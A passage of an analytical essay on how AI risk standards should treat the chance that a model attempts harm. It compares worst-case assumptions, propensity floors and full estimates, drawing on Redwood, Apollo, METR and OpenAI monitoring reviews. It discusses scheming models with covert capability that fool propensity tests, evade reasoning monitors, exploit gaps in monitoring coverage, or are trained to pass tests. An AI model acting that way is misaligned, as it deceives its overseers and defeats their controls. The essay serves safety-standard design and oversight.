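Better pumps that halved the risk from equipment failure would cut the realistic total risk by 36 percent, but they appear to cut it by only 7 percent when the total includes the worst-case fire figure. The owner would probably spend the money on fire protection and leave equipment failure, the largest real danger, unaddressed.

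Setting propensity to one could also lead RobotCorp to undervalue preventing honest mistakes. Suppose honest mistakes by its agent carry a 0.1 percent risk of a serious accident, and deliberate harm carries a conditional risk of 2 percent. If propensity is 1 percent, the total risk is about 0.12 percent, mostly from honest mistakes. Halving those mistakes through better software testing would cut the total by about 42 percent. With propensity set to one, the total is about 2.1 percent, and the same testing appears to cut it by only about 2 percent. RobotCorp could avoid this by reporting the two risks separately, but then it would have no single total to compare with a limit.

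Assuming the worst can also make a dangerous change look harmless. If an engineer assumes that a backup pump always fails, the engineer's risk estimate won't rise when the owner removes the pump. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that a model is misaligned will find no increase in risk when the developer cuts the model's alignment training.

A worst-case figure is harmless when it is negligible, because an analyst can accept it and spend the time on something else. It becomes a problem when it is large enough to dominate the total, as a conditional risk of several percent would be.

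### The price of stronger safeguards

A developer that cannot claim low propensity has to reduce the conditional risk instead. It can have people check more of the model's work, slow the model down while they do, or keep it away from tasks where it could do serious harm. These measures reduce the model's usefulness by the same amount whether or not it would ever attempt harm.

Human review takes a lot of staff time even at the present level. According to thezvi, Anthropic's researchers look at around 50 records of model activity a week, after an automatic filter has removed most of the false alarms. The filter reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine alarms. If the 50 records are mostly false alarms, then without the filter staff would have to review more than 9,000 a week. At 15 minutes each, that is full-time work for nearly 60 people.

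Whether reviewing every change is worth the cost depends on propensity, meaning how often the agent attempts sabotage. Suppose RobotCorp's agent makes 1,000 changes a day to the company's software, and each takes 10 minutes to check. Checking all of them would take 21 people, and checking a tenth would take two. If the agent tried to ship a dangerous fault, it would succeed 2 percent of the time under full review and 90 percent of the time under spot checks. At $10 million per fault, full review would save an average of $8.8 million per attempt compared with spot checks.

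If the 19 extra reviewers cost $1.9 million a year, full review pays for itself when the chance of an attempt is above about 22 percent a year. A company that assumed one attempt every year would hire them all. If it instead put the chance at 1 percent, hiring them would mean spending $1.9 million to prevent an expected loss of $88,000. A faulty robot can also injure people, but RobotCorp might prevent more injuries by spending the same sum on ordinary safety testing.

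Restricting a model can also reduce a developer's lead over competitors. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. He estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result. He also describes biologists joking about how much legitimate work the company's filters block. Anthropic accepted these losses to prevent misuse by people. A strict worst-case rule for misalignment would add similar losses for every model that could plausibly do harm.

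### Alignment without credit

Suppose alignment training lowers a model's propensity from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. With a conditional risk of 5 percent, the estimated risk falls from 0.5 percent to 0.005 percent. A worst-case rule assumes the model is misaligned, so the reported risk is 5 percent both before and after training. If the training also made the model slightly more capable and raised the conditional risk to 6 percent, the developer would have to report an increase in risk, even though the estimated risk had fallen to 0.006 percent.

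The rule doesn't penalise worse alignment either. A rival that skipped the six months of training would also report 5 percent, and could release its model half a year earlier. Developers would still have some reason to care about alignment, because customers and courts might punish them if their models misbehaved. But the standard itself would give them no further reason, and would mainly encourage them to buy more monitoring.

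There is a serious argument for ignoring propensity. If a standard rewards low propensity, developers have a reason to train their models to do well on propensity tests, and the models may learn to pass without becoming any safer. thezvi worries about this even without a formal reward, since a developer knows what it will measure and is likely to manage it. Anthropic also had Claude review the August report, and the review included the same concern. Under a worst-case rule, no money depends on the results of propensity tests, which probably makes them more trustworthy.

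If a standard gave credit for alignment, a developer that relied on low propensity would also have to gather much of its evidence again after any training run that might have changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic notes that alignment is very sensitive to the details of the final stages of training, so its April findings don't automatically extend even to similar later models.

### The value of a failed test

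Supporters of worst-case testing can reply that a failure is informative even if the model turns out to be aligned. RobotCorp might have believed that its safeguards were enough, but when Model A shows a conditional risk of 10 percent, it learns that it is also relying on the agent's good intentions. It can use the break-even propensity to estimate how much. Crossing out the propensity column in Anthropic's April report is useful for the same reason, because it shows on which pathways safety depends most on the model not trying to cause harm.

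This is a good argument for running the test and publishing the number, but a weaker one for using the number to decide whether a company may use the model. Under that rule, if A fails, RobotCorp has to reject A and may choose B, regardless of what it learned about its reliance on A's intentions.

A pass-or-fail result would also become less informative as models improve. If every leading model failed, a system that stops 90 percent of attempts would get the same result as one that stops 40 percent, and developers might start treating failure as a formality. The underlying figures would still show which safeguards needed the most work.

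### Shlegeris on conservative assumptions

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gives two main reasons for assuming the worst. Each assumption could plausibly be true of a model that safeguards can still contain, and safeguards that work under all of them should also work if some are false. The assumptions also make experiments simpler.

Besides constant hostility, Redwood's early experiments assumed that the model knows the safeguards, plans without leaving traces and coordinates perfectly with its copies. Shlegeris thinks a model could learn a lot about its developer from training data and its own work, and that a very clever person who knew some game theory could often find a nearly optimal strategy in under an hour. If developers train their models not to scheme, they may mostly eliminate the incompetent schemers, leaving the competent ones.

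Shlegeris compares the approach with Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a developer may have more control over what its model learns than a government has over what its enemies learn.

Shlegeris doesn't believe that most of the risk comes from models that fit every assumption. The first models capable of causing a catastrophe may be too clumsy or incoherent to fit them. He therefore recommends making these assumptions in only about half of AI control research.

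He had become less enthusiastic mainly because he no longer expected companies to produce safety cases this strict, since they consider his assumptions too burdensome. If AI surpasses human abilities within five years, he thinks it more likely than not that no leading company will have clear evidence that its plan would keep catastrophic risk below 1 percent a year.

Much of this is pessimism about politics. It would matter less to a committee if regulators were ready to enforce its standard, because the committee could then require the safety cases that Shlegeris doubts companies will provide voluntarily.

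He also criticizes worst-case tests for undervaluing safeguards that work only when some of the tests' assumptions are false. This criticism would apply however strong the regulator was. Suppose a cheap safeguard stops 99 percent of attempts by clumsy models but none by perfect schemers, and an expensive one stops 20 percent of attempts by either. A worst-case test ranks the expensive safeguard first. But if clumsy models account for 90 percent of the risk, the cheap safeguard removes about 89 percent of the total risk and the expensive one 20 percent.

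Shlegeris suggests spending most of the effort on worst-case tests and then giving such safeguards extra weight case by case. A research group can do that easily. A standard would have to specify how much extra weight to give, which depends on how likely each kind of model is. The worst-case assumption was meant to avoid that sort of estimate.

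## Ways a standard could treat propensity

A standard could exempt developers from stating a propensity, tell them to set it to one, give limited credit for evidence that it is low, or require a full estimate with its uncertainty. No standards body has proposed the sample requirements below.

### Exempting propensity

A standard could require a developer to measure how often its safeguards fail against a red team and to publish the result. The developer would not have to state how likely the model is to attempt harm.

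A standard could require the developer to present a control evaluation and describe the red team, the safeguards and the setting. A reviewer could then read the records, rerun some trials, and compare the tested safeguards with the ones in use. But the reviewer couldn't judge whether the deployment is safe enough, because the developer wouldn't have to use the result to estimate the risk.

RobotCorp could satisfy this rule by running an honest test, publishing a conditional risk of 60 percent and releasing the agent anyway. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar failure in older industries, "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

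A committee might respond by capping the conditional risk at, say, 2 percent, but such a cap implicitly relies on an assumption about propensity. If the tolerable risk is 1 in 10,000, a 2 percent cap is strict enough only when propensity is at most 0.5 percent, and nobody has had to defend that figure.

### Setting propensity to one

> Illustrative requirement: The developer shall calculate the risk as though the model will attempt the harm, show that the result is below the limit, and stop using the model at the first confirmed attempt.

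The developer now has to show that the red team was strong enough, that the tested safeguards are running, and that the result covers the whole deployment. It also needs a separate estimate of harm from honest mistakes.

Barrett and colleagues call a simplification a "felicitous falsehood" if it is false but true enough for the decision at hand. A developer who relies on one has to show that it is true enough. Setting propensity to one is true enough for deciding whether safeguards alone keep the risk below a limit, because the error can only make the risk look higher. But when RobotCorp is choosing between two agents, the same error can favour the more dangerous one, so the assumption is not true enough for that decision.

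A reviewer can check much of the evidence against records. In their RobotCorp safety case, Barrett and colleagues raise three challenges about timing: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capability while the claim is in force, and code already in shipped products. A reviewer could settle much of each using logs and release dates.

The easiest way to cheat is to pick a weak red team. RobotCorp could assign two inexperienced engineers with no inside knowledge for a week, record 300 failed attempts, and report a success rate below 1 percent. A reviewer could object only if the standard specified how strong the red team must be, just as a government defines the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to stop.

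### Limited credit with a floor

A standard could, for example, include this requirement: "The developer may use a propensity estimate below 100 percent if evidence from training, testing and use supports it, but the estimate shall not be below 5 percent. The developer shall assess propensity and the chance of success under the same assumption about covert capability."

A floor of 5 percent means that good behaviour can reduce the estimated risk by at most a factor of 20. A standard would set a floor because nobody knows how often propensity tests miss a model that hides its goals. The 5 percent figure is a judgement, and a committee could defend 1 percent or 20 percent on similar grounds.

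A developer claiming credit would have to report that its tests found no hidden goals and show that the tests can detect them. Souly and colleagues offer a partial example. They tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and examined whether the models could tell an evaluation from real deployment. If a model can easily tell the two apart, a clean result should earn the developer little credit.

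Reviewers can check whether the developer chose its tests before seeing the results, whether the tests catch models with goals that researchers implanted, and whether any training tasks rewarded deception.

A developer could defeat these checks by training its model, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on the tests. Reviewers could keep some tests secret, but a model that recognises tests in general would pass those too. A floor would at least limit the developer's gain to the factor of 20.

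### A full estimate

A standard could, for example, require developers to estimate the probability that the model attempts each listed harm, give a range that reflects the uncertainty, and explain how they reached both.

RobotCorp would need a prior probability that its agent has a hidden goal, a detection rate for each test, and an estimate of how often the agent will have an opportunity worth taking. A reviewer can check the arithmetic and find out which inputs matter most, but can't check the prior in the same way because there is no set of similar models to calculate it from.

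A developer who wants to pass could therefore start from a prior of 0.1 percent and describe it as expert judgement. An honest developer may be too uncertain about propensity to tell whether it passes. Suppose RobotCorp's range for propensity runs from 0.01 to 10 percent. With a conditional risk of 2 percent, the overall risk runs from 0.0002 to 0.2 percent, a range that includes the limit of 0.01 percent. The standard would have to specify which part of the range counts, or developers would quote the low end.

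An honest full estimate gives the reader more information than any of the alternatives. It is also the easiest of the four to skew, because a small change in an input that can't be checked can change the verdict.

### Why two low numbers cannot simply be multiplied

A developer who claims credit for low propensity multiplies a low probability that the model attempts harm by a low probability that the attempt succeeds. Strong covert capability could make both estimates too low, because it could let a model hide a goal during propensity tests and also get past monitors that would stop an ordinary model.

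Suppose RobotCorp puts the chance that its agent has strong covert capability at 10 percent:

| | Strong covert capability | No strong covert capability |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 10% | 90% |
| Propensity | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 80% | 5% |
| Contribution to risk | 0.8% | 0.045% |

Propensity is higher in the covert case because RobotCorp's evidence is weaker there. Suppose the company starts with a 10 percent probability that the agent has a hidden goal it would act on. If the agent passes a test that exposes 91 percent of such goals, the probability falls to about 1 percent. But if the agent can fool the test, passing provides no evidence and the probability stays at 10 percent.

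The total risk is the sum of the two contributions:

(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05) = 0.845 percent, or about 0.85 percent.

A developer who averages propensity and the chance of success separately, then multiplies the averages, will underestimate the risk. The average propensity is 1.9 percent and the average chance of success is 12.5 percent, so their product is 0.24 percent, less than a third of the true risk.

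The equation for risk is still correct, but 12.5 percent is the wrong figure to use in it, because it is the chance of success averaged over every agent that RobotCorp might have. The right figure is the average among agents that make an attempt. About 53 percent of those agents have strong covert capability, which raises the average to 44.5 percent. Multiplying that by the 1.9 percent chance of an attempt gives 0.85 percent again.

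In general, let q be the probability of strong covert capability. Write p₁ and s₁ for the propensity and the chance of success with it, and p₀ and s₀ for the same quantities without it. Then

true risk = q p₁ s₁ + (1 − q) p₀ s₀

product of averages = [q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀] × [q s₁ + (1 − q) s₀].

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

error = q (1 − q) (p₁ − p₀) (s₁ − s₀).

In RobotCorp's case this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.75, or about 0.61 percentage points, the difference between 0.85 and 0.24 percent. The error disappears if covert capability makes no difference to one of the two factors. If it raises both, multiplying the averages always gives too low a figure. The developer therefore has to assess both factors under the same assumption about covert capability, multiply them, and then average over the assumptions. Setting propensity to one avoids the problem, because p₁ and p₀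 are then equal.

To follow this rule, RobotCorp would run its control evaluation twice, once with a red team whose planning the monitors can see and once with a red team whose planning they can't. It would also estimate propensity twice, with and without the clean test results.

There is some evidence that the two factors get worse together. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model showed more signs of evaluation awareness, which weakens evidence about propensity. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which weakens the safeguards. Anthropic lists the same two worries among the limitations of its August risk assessment, saying that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common.

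About 95 percent of RobotCorp's risk comes from the covert case, so the verdict depends heavily on q, the chance of strong covert capability. With these figures, total risk stays below 1 percent only if q is below about 12 percent.

### One deployment under four rules

The agent in the table would fail RobotCorp's earlier limit of 1 in 10,000 even if it certainly had no strong covert capability, because the risk would still be 0.05 percent. Looser limits are better for comparing the rules. Here is what each rule gives for the same agent, leaving aside honest mistakes:

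| Treatment of propensity | Reported figure | Limit of 0.5% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt it | 12.5% conditional risk, no total | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Set it to one | 12.5% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Credit with a 5% floor | 1.025% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Full estimate | 0.85% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Averages multiplied by mistake | 0.24% | Pass | Pass | Pass |

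The 5 percent floor changes only one of RobotCorp's propensity estimates. The estimate for the covert case is 10 percent, which is already above the floor, but the estimate for the other case rises from 1 percent to 5 percent, adding 0.18 percentage points to the total. With a limit of 0.5 percent, the agent passes only if somebody makes the multiplication mistake and the reviewer misses it.

The full estimate also depends on how the committee treats uncertainty. If RobotCorp thinks q could range from 2 to 30 percent, the risk could range from 0.21 to 2.4 percent. An agent whose central estimate meets a 1 percent limit would fail all three limits if they applied to the top of the range.

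The choice of rule also affects which improvements lower the reported risk most. Suppose RobotCorp restricts what the agent can reach, so that even a highly covert agent succeeds in only 20 percent of attempts instead of 80. The reported risk falls to about 0.43 percent with limited credit, which passes all three limits, but only to 6.5 percent with propensity set to one, which still fails all three. If RobotCorp instead improved its ordinary monitoring, so that an agent without strong covert capability succeeded 1 percent of the time, the figure with propensity set to one would fall from 12.5 to 8.9 percent. The full estimate would barely change, since the covert case accounts for nearly all of it.

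### Grades of analysis

Nuclear PRA standards already have a way to accept both a simple analysis and a detailed one, through capability categories. An AI standard could grade the treatment of propensity in the same way:

| Grade | Treatment of propensity | Decisions it could support |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exempt | None that need a risk figure |
| Category I | Set to one | Use of a model whose safeguards alone keep the risk below the limit |
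| Category II | Credit with a floor, assessed jointly with the safeguards | Use of a model that needs propensity credit to meet the limit, and comparisons between models |

A full propensity estimate would be a natural Category III, but the nuclear societies dropped their Category III, reasoning that a standard should codify only the minimum. That reasoning seems right here too, at least until developers can defend a full estimate. A committee should also rename the grades, because "capability" already has another meaning in AI.

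Different parts of an assessment could reach different grades, as they do in nuclear practice. RobotCorp might have a detailed, realistic control evaluation and still set propensity to one.

One objection is that this lets the least informative analysis pass. A company that has never looked for hidden goals in its model could reach Category I, while reviewers would ask hard questions about every piece of evidence from a company that spent months examining its training, so some companies would probably stop looking. Feakins and colleagues report a related complaint from Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

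The less a developer knows about propensity, the better its safeguards have to be. RobotCorp's agent has a reported risk of 12.5 percent in Category I and about 1 percent in Category II. If another agent's safeguards were good enough to meet the Category I limit, its developer's ignorance of propensity wouldn't matter for the Category I decision. A developer whose safeguards aren't that good has a strong reason to gather evidence, because only evidence will lower its agent's reported risk.

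The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but it depends on the control evaluation being accurate. If the red team was too weak, a developer in Category I has nothing else to rely on and may not have noticed that its model behaves badly. Category I should therefore still require the developer to disclose what it knows about the model's conduct, including every confirmed attempt to cause harm, without giving credit for any of it. This would take little effort, and reviewers could compare what the model did with what the red team tried.

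### What current rules require

None of the main laws, codes or company frameworks appears to name a control evaluation as a substitute for a propensity estimate, and only the European code covers propensity in much detail.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act. It requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control, and it lists propensities, such as misalignment with human intent, among the sources of risk. Apollo Research notes that the code requires state-of-the-art evaluations across a range of systemic risks. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, in either words or numbers. Their definitions of risk levels must use capabilities and may also use propensities.

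The code also requires signatories to include a safety margin for evaluations that understate what a model can do, capability gains after the assessment, and safeguards that someone disables or bypasses. A developer who left propensity out would therefore have trouble complying. One who considered it, set it to one and added a margin for a weak red team would have a reasonable case for compliance, although no regulator has endorsed that reading. The code is closer to the second of the four rules than to an exemption.

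California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law leaves the method to the developer, so a framework that relied entirely on control would seem to comply. But the developer would still have to report some evidence about propensity. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

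New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also relies on published frameworks. A control argument alone would probably be acceptable there, as in California, because the developer chooses the argument. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors mainly compare a company's conduct with its published framework, they will find out whether the company ran the control evaluation it promised, but they won't necessarily ask whether a control evaluation was enough.

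Company frameworks mostly start from what a model can do. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set thresholds for whether a model has enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. The company proposes automated monitoring of written reasoning as a first safeguard for models that reach the lower threshold. This is an inability argument followed by a control argument, with no propensity estimate, so it comes closest to accepting control alone. The monitoring depends on readable reasoning, and Google DeepMind accepts that more advanced models may need something else.

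OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise ties safeguards to capability thresholds. According to thezvi, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and applied its strongest safeguards yet. To address misalignment risk, the framework offers several possible claims, including that the model lacks the necessary ability, that it is aligned, and that oversight would contain it. The oversight claim alone might be enough under the framework as written, but in practice OpenAI now also demands evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so a good control result would not be enough to release a model.

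### What embedded evaluators could verify

Whether propensity credit is meaningful depends on what evidence the reviewer can see. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report when they reviewed its misalignment assessment in October 2026. For a November review of a different section, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A standard that gives propensity credit would need to give reviewers the same right, because readers otherwise couldn't know that a figure rested on hidden evidence.

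Embedded evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving them the same access as employees. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether monitoring covers every deployment.

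One early exercise shows how much difference this could make to a control argument. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine the monitoring of its internal agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that the monitoring could reach only 75 to 94 percent of what agents using models at the level of GPT-5.5 or above did internally. If 1 percent of attempts succeed on monitored work and all succeed elsewhere, as in RobotCorp's earlier case, a developer that assumed full coverage would report a 1 percent success rate, but an agent that chose its moments at random would succeed about 7 percent of the time at 94 percent coverage and 26 percent of the time at 75 percent coverage.

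The researchers also found several new weaknesses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI was expanding the system during the exercise and has since reported fixing every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. A reviewer working under a standard would need the full report and would have to check the system again after the fixes.

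Propensity is harder to verify, even from inside a developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) holds that any developer must be able to claim favourable answers to the four questions in its OpenAI assessment, which cover training incentives, test results, internal use and detectable reasoning.

Evaluators should examine the claim about detectable reasoning first, because the claims about tests and internal use depend on it. A record of no attempts means little if a model could plan an attempt without leaving evidence. Examining this claim would also give RobotCorp its best evidence about q, the probability of strong covert capability. The claim about training depends less on detectable reasoning, since evaluators can inspect the tasks and rewards without relying on the model's behaviour.

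OpenAI's first agreements with embedded assessors cover parts of this. Apollo Research will examine all four claims over four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the other three engagements:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
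- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

Transluce's work is directly relevant to the detection rate, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the most capable ones.

Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can reveal that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The paper calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the agreement. They show an outside reviewer where evidence is missing, though they don't supply it, and a standard could refuse credit for claims that depend on that evidence.

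thezvi welcomes the agreements but complains that they fall well short of employee-level access. The assessors have no access to Slack, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. That last gap matters most when a standard sets propensity to one. The low risk figure then depends on a promise to stop at the first confirmed attempt, and somebody independent has to be in a position to see whether the company keeps it.

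Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, but warns that this may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A standard could give the findings weight by requiring developers to use an independent evaluator and giving no credit to propensity claims that no such evaluator has been able to check.
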